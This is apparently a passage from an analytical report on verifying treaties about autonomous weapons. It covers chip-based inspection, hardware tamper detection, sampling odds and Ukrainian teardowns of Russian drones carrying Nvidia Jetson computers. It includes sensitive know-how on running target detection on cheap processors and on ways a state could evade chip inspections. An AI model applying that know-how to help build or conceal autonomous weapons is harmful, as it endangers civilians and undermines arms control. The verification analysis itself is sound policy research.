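The absence of an AI chip is most informative for large weapons that have to interpret a complicated scene quickly. An armoured vehicle driving itself through a town might have six cameras, each feeding the largest detector in the table. One camera at 30 frames a second needs 5.8 trillion operations a second. The Xeon manages about 370 billion, so the vehicle would need sixteen of them per camera, or about 95 in all. A single Jetson could handle one camera. Newer server processors with more cores would reduce the number, but an inspector who found only one ordinary CPU could be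 fairly sure that the vehicle was not processing all six camera feeds this way.

Mittelsteadt makes a similar argument about large drones and autonomous vehicles. They must react in real time, and a military that spends millions of dollars on an autonomous weapon will presumably buy the best chips for it. The argument is reasonable, but it covers less than treaty negotiators would want. A vehicle without an AI chip probably cannot drive itself through a busy town, but it could run a small object detector on video from one camera to aim a gun. A large vehicle also has enough room and electrical power for a cabinet of ordinary processors.

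A search can also be informative when a weapon has hardly any computing power. Suppose the only processor in a small bomb can perform 100 million operations a second. It would need 55 seconds to examine one image with the smallest detector, and the bomb would land before it finished. In such a case, the inspector is checking the weapon's total computing power, whatever kind of chip provides it.

States could cap the computing power in a class of weapon. Lamberth and Scharre include restrictions on computing hardware among the possible ways to verify AI arms control. A cap would be hard to set for remotely operated drones, because they need a decent processor to compress their video. According to CNX Software's specifications, the Jetson uses one or two of its six CPU cores to compress high-definition video at 30 frames a second. A processor that can do this in software might also run a small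 object-detection model at a few frames a second. States could require a separate chip that only compresses video, but then inspectors would have to confirm that it did nothing else.

Most small drones have enough ordinary computing to find a truck, so an inspector can conclude very little from the lack of an AI chip. Mittelsteadt acknowledged in 2021 that CPUs might be enough for small drones and that finding no AI chip in one would not be enough for verification.

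### Chips with permitted uses

Finding an AI chip is also weak evidence of a violation, because the chip may be doing something the treaty allows. The V2U drone uses a Jetson as its central processor. According to iHLS, the drone can identify and attack targets independently, but it also appears to navigate by comparing its camera images with stored images of the terrain. If the owner deleted the targeting software, the drone would still need a computer to navigate, so an inspector would still find a Jetson.

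Jamming gives armies a good reason to install such chips. UNN's *Без GPS и постоянной связи*, a Ukrainian news report from September 2026, describes drones and missiles that use AI to recognise targets and to navigate and correct their route under jamming. Navigation by camera does not require modern AI. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* notes that Tomahawk cruise missiles matched images of the terrain in the 1980s. Negotiators could therefore ask states to go back to older methods, but Molfar and AIN explain that states would refuse because the AI versions are cheaper, smaller and easier to move from one weapon to another.

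Some permitted tasks need more computing than picking a target. Ultralytics offers a small model that estimates how far away everything in a picture is, which could help a drone avoid trees. It needs 46.9 billion operations per image, more than eight times as many as the smallest object detector. The Xeon takes 272 milliseconds to run it, compared with 39 for the detector. A designer might well add an AI chip for avoiding trees and run the target detector on the CPU.

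Suppose inspectors search 100 small drones, and 10 of them illegally choose their own targets, 5 using an AI chip and 5 using only a CPU. Of the 90 legal drones, 60 use AI chips to navigate. If the inspectors flag every drone with an AI chip, 5 of the 65 flagged drones are illegal (one in 13), compared with 5 of the 35 they pass (one in 7). In this invented example, a first pass based on AI chips could send inspectors to the drones that are less likely to be illegal.

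The number of false alarms depends on the treaty's rule. If it bans all machine-learned models from the weapon, a navigation model is a violation, and an alarm over the chip that runs it is correct. An alarm over a graphics processor that only sharpens the picture with ordinary code would still be false. If the treaty requires only that people select targets and fire, nearly every chip the inspectors find could have a lawful use. Even a target detector could be lawful if it only follows a truck that a person has chosen.

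### AI at the other end of the radio link

Mittelsteadt's presumption also requires that no AI outside the subsystem can reach it. A remotely operated drone as a whole cannot meet this condition, because it receives its orders by radio. The drone could send its video to a ground station, where a computer with AI chips picks out a truck and sends back the command to release a weapon. The inspector would find the same camera, processor and radio on this drone as on one flown by a person.

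Inspectors could also search the ground station, but its computer might pass the video to a distant computer. The V2U carried a modem for mobile phone networks, with a SIM card from a Ukrainian operator, so its link was not limited to one control room. To rule out remote AI, inspectors would have to trace each firing command back to a person, which a search for chips cannot do.

Remote AI fails when the enemy jams the link, but wherever the link holds, it could let a few people run far more drones than they could fly by hand.

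The test can give the wrong result if inspectors apply it literally to a whole drone. A drone with no radio and no AI chip would pass, even if a small detector running on its CPU chose the targets. A drone that really was remotely operated would fail because of its radio. The test makes more sense for a single subsystem with few connections, which inspectors can trace. Even then, they would need to know that the subsystem's own processor was too weak to run a detector.

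### Slow, but fast enough

CPUs can run AI too, so a weapon without AI chips could still be autonomous. Mittelsteadt replies that if running on a CPU makes the weapon too slow to be a real threat, regulators need not worry much about it, and its owner will have little use for it. This fits Paul Nitze's standard, which allows for small violations.

Whether a processor is too slow depends on the target. A drone flying at 20 metres a second that first sees a parked truck from 200 metres away has ten seconds before it arrives. In that time, a Raspberry Pi could process about 150 images with the smallest detector, or three with the largest. At 15 frames a second, a truck driving at 54 kilometres an hour moves only one metre between frames. A fast aircraft is harder to follow, and a few extra milliseconds could decide whether the drone hits it.

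A weapon does not need expensive computing to be useful, even against fast targets. *A hobby computer, a cheap airframe, and a Russian jet drone* (Zoria, 2026) describes how a Ukrainian Zirka interceptor drone brought down a jet-powered Russian attack drone. Software on the interceptor detected the target, tracked it and steered towards it, while the crew mostly managed the closing speed. *Bảng mạch giá 50 USD giúp UAV Nga 'vượt nhiễu'* (2026), an article in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, reports that Russia fitted its Geran attack drones with a $50 board based on a Raspberry Pi, to help them find targets and withstand jamming. Neither case proves that a CPU did all the computing, since a hobby computer can take an add-on accelerator.

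*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how drones can run useful AI on modest hardware. Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets for particular jobs, so the models run quickly on cheap chips. The report says that onboard target recognition lets a drone lock on to a target up to 2 kilometres away. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the report, says in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) that such systems often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. That is a significant military advantage, even if a person still chooses the target.

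Some evidence also supports Mittelsteadt. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025), drawing on an investigation by the Kyiv Independent, reports that Ukraine had deployed thousands of drones with AI, but that full autonomy remained "well out of reach" because small drones could not carry enough computing power. More autonomous drones have tended to use better chips. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) describes a drone that carried a Jetson Orin, which a chip search would have flagged.

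But the engineers who built these drones had no reason to hide their chips, because nobody was going to inspect them. Under a treaty, they could accept a slower processor and a simpler model, and the examples from Ukraine suggest that the drone might still be worth having. The cost would hardly stop them, since Raspberry Pis for a thousand drones would cost $65,000 at $65 each.

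## Finding out what a chip really is

A search for AI chips works only if the inspectors can tell what they have found. Suppose a treaty lets a remotely operated drone carry a chip that only compresses video. The inspectors open the casing and find a black square labeled with a compression chip's part number. They may want to know whether the silicon inside matches the number, whether it also contains a neural accelerator, or whether somebody has altered a few of its circuits. Finding a few altered circuits requires far closer inspection than checking a part number, and closer inspection generally costs more and exposes more of the owner's secrets.

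### Checks that leave the chip intact

The easiest check is to read the markings and compare them with the manufacturer's catalogue and the owner's declared list of serial numbers. This takes minutes and reveals little beyond the maker and model. But counterfeiters print false numbers on chips. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, warn that a re-marked chip may still behave plausibly in electrical tests.

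Specialists in detecting counterfeits also compare a chip's package and metal legs with those of a genuine one. The paper *FedEDAuth* (2026) describes a newer method that uses terahertz radiation, which lies between microwaves and infrared. Genuine and counterfeit packages return different signals, so the inspector doesn't have to open them. But checking the package would reveal little about an extra circuit inside a chip from the usual factory.

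An X-ray of the circuit board shows the wiring between the chips, and an X-ray of a single package shows how large the silicon is and whether there is a second piece underneath. An ordinary X-ray takes minutes and does no harm. Commercial 3D X-ray scanners can typically resolve details of 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026). That is thousands of times finer than the missile images from Votkinsk, but the smallest wires in a modern chip may be only a few nanometres across, so inspectors would see almost nothing of the chip's design.

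Electrical testing shows what the chip does. In a functional test, the inspectors feed in signals and check the output. This is quick, but a chip that compresses video correctly will pass even if it can also do other things. Thummala and colleagues consider such tests almost useless for detecting changes that don't affect the chip's normal behaviour.

Thummala and colleagues measured the power consumption of a small microcontroller of a kind that might manage the motors and battery on a drone. They recorded the current it drew while encrypting blocks of data, collecting 2,000 recordings with normal software and 2,000 with software they had tampered with. A neural network learned the pattern of the normal recordings and then flagged any recording that didn't fit. This approach needs no examples of tampering, but it needs trusted chips to learn from, and the network must be retrained for every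 new type of chip or test program.

The test also covers only what the chip does while the instrument is recording. The researchers included one change, a hidden command that the test never used, as an example of something their method should not be able to detect. An accelerator that stayed idle during the test might escape notice for the same reason. Owners would object to the test because attackers have long used power measurements to extract encryption keys. The inspectors could reduce that risk by testing the chip with agreed data and no real keys.

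### Opening the package

A laboratory can examine the circuits themselves by removing the package, grinding and etching away the silicon, and photographing what is left with an electron microscope, but this destroys the chip. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how reliably this method finds very small changes. They used four chips, one from each of the manufacturing generations known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Lower numbers mean smaller circuits.

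A digital chip consists largely of standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform one simple operation, such as giving a 1 only when both inputs are 1. Filler cells take up the gaps and compute nothing. One group of researchers, the Red Team, was to make ten changes to each chip. In four of them a logic cell would replace a filler cell, and in the other six one logic cell would replace another. Nobody can rearrange the cells of a finished chip, so Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains that Thorben Moos, who had designed the chips, altered the design files instead. The chips then differed from their files just as if a factory had tampered with them.

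The Blue Team received the chips and the altered files but didn't know where the changes were. It removed silicon from the back of the chips until the lowest layer, which holds the cells, was visible. It took several thousand pictures, stitched them together and laid the design file over the result. Software then cropped out the image of each cell. Where the file showed filler, the software checked for bright dots, which are the vertical metal connections that logic cells have and filler cells lack. Where the file showed a logic cell, the software compared its image with that of another cell of the same type.

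| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area photographed | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Added logic cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced logic cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |

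The Blue Team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. It also raised 517 false alarms, so only about one flagged cell in 15 was a real change. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. According to Ruhr University Bochum, a single hair could hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The false alarms are a minor problem because a person can look through 517 pictures in a few hours. The three misses are more worrying because all were on the chip with the smallest circuits, and many newer chips have even smaller circuits.

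In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) applied a better method to the same pictures. For each type of cell, they combined 50 examples into one clean map of the bright dots, then compared every cell with the maps. This caught all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the Blue Team had missed. False alarms fell to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip but rose above 5,000 on the 65-nanometre chip, where the software mistook bright flaws in the pictures for connections.

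They also found that on every chip some cells with different functions look nearly identical in such pictures, and that this is more common on the 28-nanometre chip. A sharper microscope would not solve this by itself. Designers can leave the lookalike cells out of a new chip, which added only 0.013% to the chip's area in a trial design. This helps only if the designer wants inspectors to be able to check the chip.

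The chips in the study were also tiny. If a drone's main processor had 100 square millimetres of circuits, the same microscope would need about five months to photograph it at the 28-nanometre rate.

An inspector who only wants to know whether a chip contains a neural accelerator has an easier job than the Blue Team. The accelerator's rows of multiply-accumulate circuits would probably show up as a large, regular block, so the inspector could look for it in coarser pictures without checking every cell.

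### Who would hand over the design?

The Blue Team needed the design files because a picture of a cell does not show what should be there. The files listed the position and type of every cell, which the team could compare with the picture. Thummala and colleagues warn that interpreting such images becomes subjective and prone to error without a trusted reference.

A state might not have the design files to give. Companies that design commercial chips own the files and share them with the factory. The Russian V2U drone ran on an Nvidia computer, and Nvidia would have little reason to send its designs to inspectors at Russia's request. A state that designed its own chip would have the files, but factories use them to make the chip, so a rival who obtained them might be able to copy it. The researchers were careful even with designs made for a doctoral project. Their published dataset, *Back-Side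 SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, gives only the outlines of the cells, with code names in place of their types.

The study also assumed that the designer was honest and that the tampering happened in the factory or during transport. Under a treaty, the state that supplies the files may be the suspect. If its engineers had designed an accelerator into the video chip, the files would include it and the chip would match them. The inspectors would then have to understand the design as well as compare it with the chip.

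*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors evaluate a chip's design and then confirm that a few randomly selected chips follow it. The proposal concerns new chips with built-in treaty controls, whose makers would be cooperating from the start. It would be harder to apply to chips already inside weapons.

For a commercial chip, inspectors could do without the files by buying the same model from the manufacturer and comparing pictures of the two. Dorschel and colleagues cite several earlier projects that compared chips directly. The bought chip would show what the model normally looks like, and the weapon's owner would reveal nothing that a rival couldn't learn by buying one too. This method wouldn't work for a custom military chip, because inspectors couldn't buy a matching one.

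Kowitt and colleagues kept modern chips out of their warhead instrument because they thought inspectors could not rule out hidden circuits. The Blue Team's results suggest that this is too pessimistic when inspectors have an honest design file and are allowed to destroy the chip. The original judgement still looks right for a chip that has to go back into the drone and work.

### X-raying the circuits

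An X-ray method that showed the circuits without destroying the chip would solve much of this problem. Fonseca and colleagues, at the US standards institute NIST, built a laboratory scanner that resolves details as small as 75 to 80 nanometres. They used it on a chip from the 130-nanometre generation, which is older than any of the Blue Team's. A new detector cut the scanning time from about 240 hours to just over 10, and the researchers estimate that two hours would have been enough.

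Those hours of scanning covered only 1,200 cubic micrometres, a volume too small to see. At 10 hours for each volume of that size, scanning the same layers across one square millimetre would take about three years. Even at two hours each, it would take more than seven months. The chip would also be unusable afterwards, because Fonseca and colleagues had to thin it to six layers of circuitry on a sliver of silicon and coat the back with platinum.

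Much finer images are possible at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes imaging a commercial chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres. The Swiss researchers cut out a sample less than 5 micrometres wide. They had earlier developed a version of the technique for flat samples, which needs no such cutting, and used it to image a 16-nanometre chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. An inspector can't bring a synchrotron to an air base, so the owner would have to let the chip be taken to one.

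The owner would also reveal a great deal about the chip. *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (2024) reports that the images allowed a detailed study of the chip's design and manufacture, down to individual transistors. An information barrier could keep such images from the inspectors, but both sides would then have to trust the computer inside the barrier.

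| Method | Finest detail | Time | Cost | Does the chip survive? | What the inspector learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the markings | What the eye can see | Minutes | Very low | Yes | Maker and model, if the markings are genuine |
| X-ray of board and package | 300 nm to 1 µm with a 3D scanner | Minutes for a flat picture, longer in 3D | Moderate | Yes | Wiring of the board, size of the silicon |
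| Electrical testing | No image | Quick once set up for that type of chip | Low to moderate | Yes | Behaviour, and possibly encryption keys |
| Opening the chip, electron microscope | A few nm | 1 to 2 days of photography per mm² or so, plus preparation | High | No | Position and type of the logic cells |
| Laboratory X-ray of the circuits | 75–80 nm | 2 to 10 hours for a speck | High | No, because of the thinning | Wiring inside the chip |
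| Synchrotron X-ray | 4 nm | Depends on the area | Very high | Not at 4 nm | The design down to single transistors |

The cost ratings are rough. Courbon (2019) compared ways to reverse-engineer a chip and similarly rated X-ray imaging as the most demanding and imaging only the transistor layer as the least.

### Programmable chips

All these imaging methods rely on a chip's function being fixed by its circuits. The function of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers configure after it leaves the factory, also depends on bits stored in its thousands of small cells. A simple cell might have two inputs and four stored bits, one for each combination of inputs: 00, 01, 10 and 11. An engineer can load 0001, so that the cell gives a 1 only when both inputs are 1, or 0110, so that it gives a 1 only when the inputs differ, and the cell will look the same either way.

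An FPGA's configuration file sets the bits in all its cells and the connections between them. Engineers can configure the same chip to compress video in the morning and run a neural network in the afternoon. Many FPGAs lose their settings when the power goes off and reload them from a separate memory chip at the next start, so a laboratory that opened one would find no settings stored in it.

A picture would still show that the chip was an FPGA and how many cells it had, and the number of cells limits the size of the network it could run. To find out what the chip did, the inspectors would have to read its configuration file, which would expose the kind of secret that hardware inspection was supposed to protect. They could record a hash of the file and check it on later visits, but between visits the owner could load another file and then put the old one back.

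Whether a chip can be reconfigured also affects how long a finding about it lasts. A finding that a chip with fixed circuits is only a video compressor holds until somebody replaces the chip, but a finding about an FPGA's function can become outdated in seconds because its circuits can be reconfigured. If inspectors treated every FPGA as a possible AI chip, they would flag many that only process signals from a radio or camera. An ordinary processor poses the same problem, since its function depends on the software it runs.

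### How many drones to examine

Thummala and colleagues estimate that the most thorough examinations take days to weeks per device, so inspectors could not examine every chip in a large drone fleet. They would have to choose drones at random, as the American inspectors at Votkinsk chose which missile canisters to open.

Suppose a state declares 1,000 drones and 50 of them carry an undeclared chip. The inspectors pick 45. The chance that the first drone is clean is 950 in 1,000. If it is, the chance for the second is 949 in 999, and so on. Multiplying all 45 fractions gives the chance that the inspectors miss every altered drone, so the chance that they find at least one is

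$$1-\frac{950}{1000}\times\frac{949}{999}\times\cdots\times\frac{906}{956}\approx 0.906,$$

or about 90%. They needn't examine half the fleet, or even a tenth of it.

The chance of detection depends heavily on how many drones the state has altered. If it altered 10 drones instead of 50, the same sample would give inspectors only a 37% chance of finding one, and they would need to examine about 205 drones to get back to 90%. If it altered only one, the original sample would give them a 4.5% chance. Sampling therefore suits a treaty that tolerates small violations, since inspectors are most likely to catch large ones.

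The calculation also assumes that inspectors always recognise an undeclared chip when they examine one. If they recognised it only seven times in ten, their chance of finding any of the 50 would fall from 90% to about 80%. False alarms are a bigger problem. Thummala and colleagues suggest setting their power test so that it flags 1% to 5% of legal chips. At 5%, testing one chip in each of 45 legal drones would produce at least one false alarm about 90% of the time, as often as a perfect test would find a real violation. At 1%, the figure would still be 36%. An alarm from such a test could therefore justify a closer examination of the chip, but not an accusation.

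If the closer examination meant opening the chip, the owner would lose it. Replacing 45 Jetson computers at $399 each would cost about $18,000, which is very little for an air force. Time would be a bigger obstacle. Even for chips as small as the Blue Team's 28-nanometre one, photographing and analysing 45 of them would take one microscope about 75 days, not counting preparation. Drones also contain several chips. Thummala and colleagues point out that the small controllers that switch on motors or watch the battery usually get little scrutiny, although they can control functions that matter for safety.

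Random selection covers only declared drones. A state that kept its altered drones in an undeclared warehouse would pass every inspection, however many declared drones the inspectors took apart.

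## AI computers in the wreckage of Russian weapons

Investigators can inspect a crashed drone even if its owner never declared it. Ukrainian specialists have taken apart Russian drones and missiles throughout the war, without Russia's consent, and since 2023 they have repeatedly found small Nvidia computers inside. These teardowns are the closest thing so far to a real inspection of weapons for AI.

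Press reports about the finds often fail to distinguish three claims that need different evidence. The easiest to prove is that the weapon carried a computer built to run AI. A clear photograph may be enough, especially if the manufacturer recognises the part. Proving that the computer ran a vision model (a machine-learned model that recognises things in pictures) is harder, because investigators have to read the computer's memory and find the model's file, a program that loads it and ideally a log of what it detected in flight. The hardest claim is that the weapon chose its target without a human. Investigators would need to find software that can start an attack by itself, rule out commands from a person during the flight, and check that nobody had selected the same object before launch.

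### Drones that an operator could still reach

The Lancet-3 is a small Russian drone that dives into its target and explodes. In *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, Faragasso identified an Nvidia Jetson TX2 module, a predecessor of the Jetson Orin, from published teardowns and photographs of downed drones. Ukrainian military intelligence had posted some of the photographs and private individuals others. The report's summary says that the module lets the Lancet seek and track objects autonomously. The body is more careful, saying that the drone "reportedly" attacks by itself, and that a two-person crew launches it and a ground operator controls it. It also describes a more limited use for the module, spotting possible targets and passing them to the operator.

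An interview with a Russian Lancet operator gives better evidence about the drone's software. In the interview, cited in CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the operator described switching on an AI feature called "Ira" that takes over the final approach. The researchers traced the name to IRRA, image-recognition software that the manufacturer uses in its civilian drones. So the Lancet probably runs a vision model, but in this account a person has already chosen the target. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a Lancet attacking a fast-moving target thought a person had steered it all the way to the target.

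Ukrainian military intelligence published its findings on the V2U, the attack drone with a Jetson Orin and a mobile phone modem, on 9 June 2025. Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense intelligence publishes data on new Russian strike UAV with AI* (2025) reports the agency's claims that the drone could search for and select targets by itself and that an operator could also fly it by video over the phone network. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, which draws on the same analysis, reports only that the AI recognises objects and can guide the drone to a target. A drone that can work either way might have flown under human control on the day it crashed.

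CSIS reports that V2U drones intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems, while those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external link. It adds that the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, an earlier detector in the same family as YOLO26. But CSIS also says that the drone recognises vehicles and people by contrast, shape and motion rather than by category. That description fits a simpler tracking program better, because a YOLO detector gives every object it finds a category label. An investigator with the model file could quickly determine which kind of program the drone uses.

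CSIS also cites the drones' behaviour as evidence. In May 2025, a group of seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled together and then attacked. CSIS concludes that the drones decided to do this themselves. But the V2Us that Ukraine recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator watching the video could have redirected the group. The same behaviour in November would have been much stronger evidence.

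The MS001 is a version of the Shahed, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design. Ukrainian forces shot one down in the Sumy region in June 2025. In UNN's *The HUR showed the innards of the modernized Shahed-136 with a camera*, Ukrainian military intelligence lists a Jetson Orin, an infrared camera, a radio modem and video transmission equipment. The agency said the Jetson compared the camera's pictures with stored models so the drone could correct its aim or select a target automatically. In Litnarovych's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*, an analysis from the agency says only that the computer was "believed to enable" target recognition, and that nobody had confirmed whether AI changed the drone's route to avoid air defences.

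Ukrainian Major General Vladyslav Klochkov went much further, calling the MS001 a "digital predator" that picks the most valuable target and strikes without outside commands, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. His list of its technology includes a radio modem and programmable chips (FPGAs) for "onboard adaptive logic". Litnarovych reports that the FPGA processes signals and replaced Chinese chips used in earlier versions. Nobody can tell what an FPGA does by looking at it, which makes such guesses easy to make.

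More than a year later, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on electronic warfare, was still describing AI in Shaheds as something to come. He said in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that full automation of the Shahed was only a matter of time. In September 2026, he said the same about using neural networks to identify targets in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). He may have meant routine use rather than trials. Even so, the 2025 claims about what the MS001 did seem to be based largely on the parts it carried.

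### The Molniya and the petrol station

The Molniya is a cheap drone made of foam and plywood. Russia launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025, according to CSIS. On the ordinary Molniya, the operator marks a target and software follows that moving patch of contrast in the video, even if the radio link fails. The software doesn't identify whether the target is a tank or a tractor. *"Molniya" with AI* (StateWatch, 2025) calls this a video tracker marketed as artificial intelligence. An inspector who relied on the marketing would wrongly flag thousands of drones under a treaty that banned only machine-learned models.

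In 2026 Beskrestnov reported a Molniya drone with no control antenna, only a camera and a computer. He had seen the same arrangement in the V2U and concluded that navigation, target search and attack were becoming fully autonomous. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* notes that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed which chip the drone carried. At that point, the main evidence for autonomy was the missing antenna.

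Much better evidence came from Zaporizhzhia, where a Molniya hit a wall near a petrol station on 6 July 2026 and killed three people. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times report, says Ukrainian officials and forensic investigators found that the drones used there and at other attack sites in the city had Jetson Orin computers and no antennas. The memory was not encrypted, so investigators could see stored pictures of the terrain and code that showed what the drone had learned to attack, such as propane tanks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same report, adds that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.

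The code is better evidence that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI than the Nvidia module, which Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer was "the best proof". A module shows only what software the drone could have run, and the Lancet carried one even though a crew directed it. Code that lists kinds of target is strong evidence of a vision model, and the stored terrain pictures explain how the drone could navigate without an operator.

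The missing antenna makes a remote pilot unlikely, but it does not show that a machine chose what to hit. Kramer notes that people fly some drones through a fibre-optic cable, which needs no antenna, so an investigator would also have to look for a cable connection. Other drones fly to coordinates that somebody entered before launch. They need no operator in flight, but a human has still chosen the target. In Zaporizhzhia, the argument that a machine chose the target depends on both the missing antenna and the code.

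The evidence is also stronger for this kind of drone than for the one that killed the three people. Officials showed the Times two other drones that had failed to explode. Reporters photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they were Jetson Orins. Meduza points out that the article doesn't show the wreck of the fatal drone. Accounts differ on where the readable data came from. Kramer and Meduza say the unencrypted computer came from the drone used in the attack, whereas The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says experts found the computers in the wreckage of other drones.

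If the officials are right, a person programmed the drone to fly to one particular petrol station, and near the end the drone looked for propane tanks by itself. Russia could then argue that a human had selected the petrol station as the target and that the software only chose where to hit it. The Congressional Research Service counts some fire-and-forget missiles as having a human in the loop for a similar reason. Ukraine could reply that nobody had looked at the station as it was that day, or decided that this tank should explode next to these people. A treaty would have to specify how precisely a person must identify a target, because inspectors cannot settle that argument by examining the wreckage.

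### A cruise missile and the resale market

On 12 August 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence reported a Jetson Orin in the S-71M Monokhrom, a new Russian cruise missile. The agency said only that the part "may indicate" the use of AI, according to Levytska in *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*. The missile might use the module to navigate by camera rather than to select targets.

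The module was made in March 2025, according to The Insider's reading of its markings, so Russia must have finished that missile later. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* notes that this model came out after Nvidia had closed its Russian offices in 2022 and stopped selling there directly, so the module must have reached Russia indirectly.

Nvidia attributes the presence of its modules in Russian weapons to resale. In 2025 it told Tom's Hardware that the modules were consumer products for students, developers and startups, and that it would cut off any distributor that broke US export controls. In August 2026 it said that used Jetsons were available through many resellers. According to The Insider, Nvidia says a manufacturer cannot track each device after it is sold. Investigators may therefore be able to trace a serial number only to the first buyer.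 Resale also makes it hard to keep AI out of weapons by controlling who can buy the chips, at least when a drone needs only one that costs a few hundred dollars.

The finds support the three claims to very different degrees:

| Weapon | Link to an operator | AI computer aboard | Vision model ran | Weapon chose its target without a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet-3 | Yes | Yes | Probably, from an operator's account | Doubtful |
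| V2U, June–July 2025 | Yes, by mobile network | Yes | Probably | Possible |
| V2U, October–November 2025 | None found | Yes | Probably | Likely |
| Shahed MS001 | Radio modem and video link | Yes | Unproven | Unproven |
| Beskrestnov's Molniya | No antenna | Computer found, chip unconfirmed | Unproven | Possible |
| Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia | No antenna or radio signals | Yes, confirmed by Nvidia | Very likely, from code on the computer | Likely, if a tank within a chosen site counts as a target |
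| S-71M | Not reported | Yes | Unproven | Unproven |

### Evidence from one side of a war

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in how others interpret it. ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026), from the Ukrainian defence ministry's news agency, quotes military intelligence saying that the find shows the need for tighter sanctions. Ukraine therefore has good reason to identify chips correctly, since Nvidia can check the photographs. It has less reason to be careful about claims of autonomy, because a Western chip in a Russian missile is an argument for sanctions whatever software it ran.

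Most outside confirmation concerns the hardware. The Times photographed two computers and Nvidia recognised them, but the published accounts rely on Ukrainian officials for what the memory contained. CSIS had its own sources on the Russian side, including more than 150 Telegram channels, but its account of the V2U relies on Ukrainian technical analysis.

Under a treaty, investigators would also have to show that nobody had changed the data after the crash. Anyone who finds a computer with unencrypted memory can usually write files to it as well as read them. Nothing suggests that Ukraine did this, but Russia could allege it, and an outsider would have trouble disproving the charge. If neutral experts copied the memory before anyone else worked on it and recorded a hash of the copy, later investigators could check that they were looking at the same data. The experts would still need to know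 who had held the wreck before they arrived.

Ukraine has tested autonomous weapons too, but the evidence came from people rather than wreckage. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a Ukrainian drone manufacturer's statement that ten autonomous quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut about two years earlier, with instructions to destroy whatever they met, and killed two Russian soldiers. A maker can explain what the software was supposed to do and whether a person was watching, which investigators might never learn from wreckage. But makers may decide not to talk, or may exaggerate what their products can do.

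The evidence was thinner in an earlier case in Libya. In March 2021, a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, recounts that the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 this way, while acknowledging that Turkish platforms could field the technology. The phrase "remotely engaged" is ambiguous, since it could also describe an attack by a remote pilot. Both sides could accept that the drone was capable of autonomy and still disagree about what it had done. Settling the dispute would have required a record from the attack, such as a flight log or the commands the drone received. Ukraine's description of the code in Zaporizhzhia is much more detailed than what was public about the Kargu-2, but it too mostly concerns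 what the drone could do rather than what it did in its last seconds.

### Kallenborn's case for checking after use

Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, argues that arms control for autonomous weapons should focus on their use. Traditional verification looks for production and purchases, which works for nuclear weapons because they need rare materials and large plants. Building a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills, and hobbyists have built paintball turrets that aim and fire by themselves. Kallenborn therefore wants investigators to determine, during or after combat, whether a weapon acted autonomously, so that other states can punish the user. Kallenborn aims to discourage the worst violations and build a norm, but does not expect to stop autonomous weapons completely.

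Some of the evidence would come from watching a battle. If a weapon reacts much faster than a person could, or hundreds of drones adjust together to an unexpected event, people are probably not controlling each weapon individually. Other evidence would come from downed drones, which may hold flight logs, images and video. Intercepted messages, training manuals and official policy could also help. Kallenborn admits that armies may encrypt their drones or make them self-destruct, and that investigators have far fewer reference copies of software for military drones than for commercial ones.

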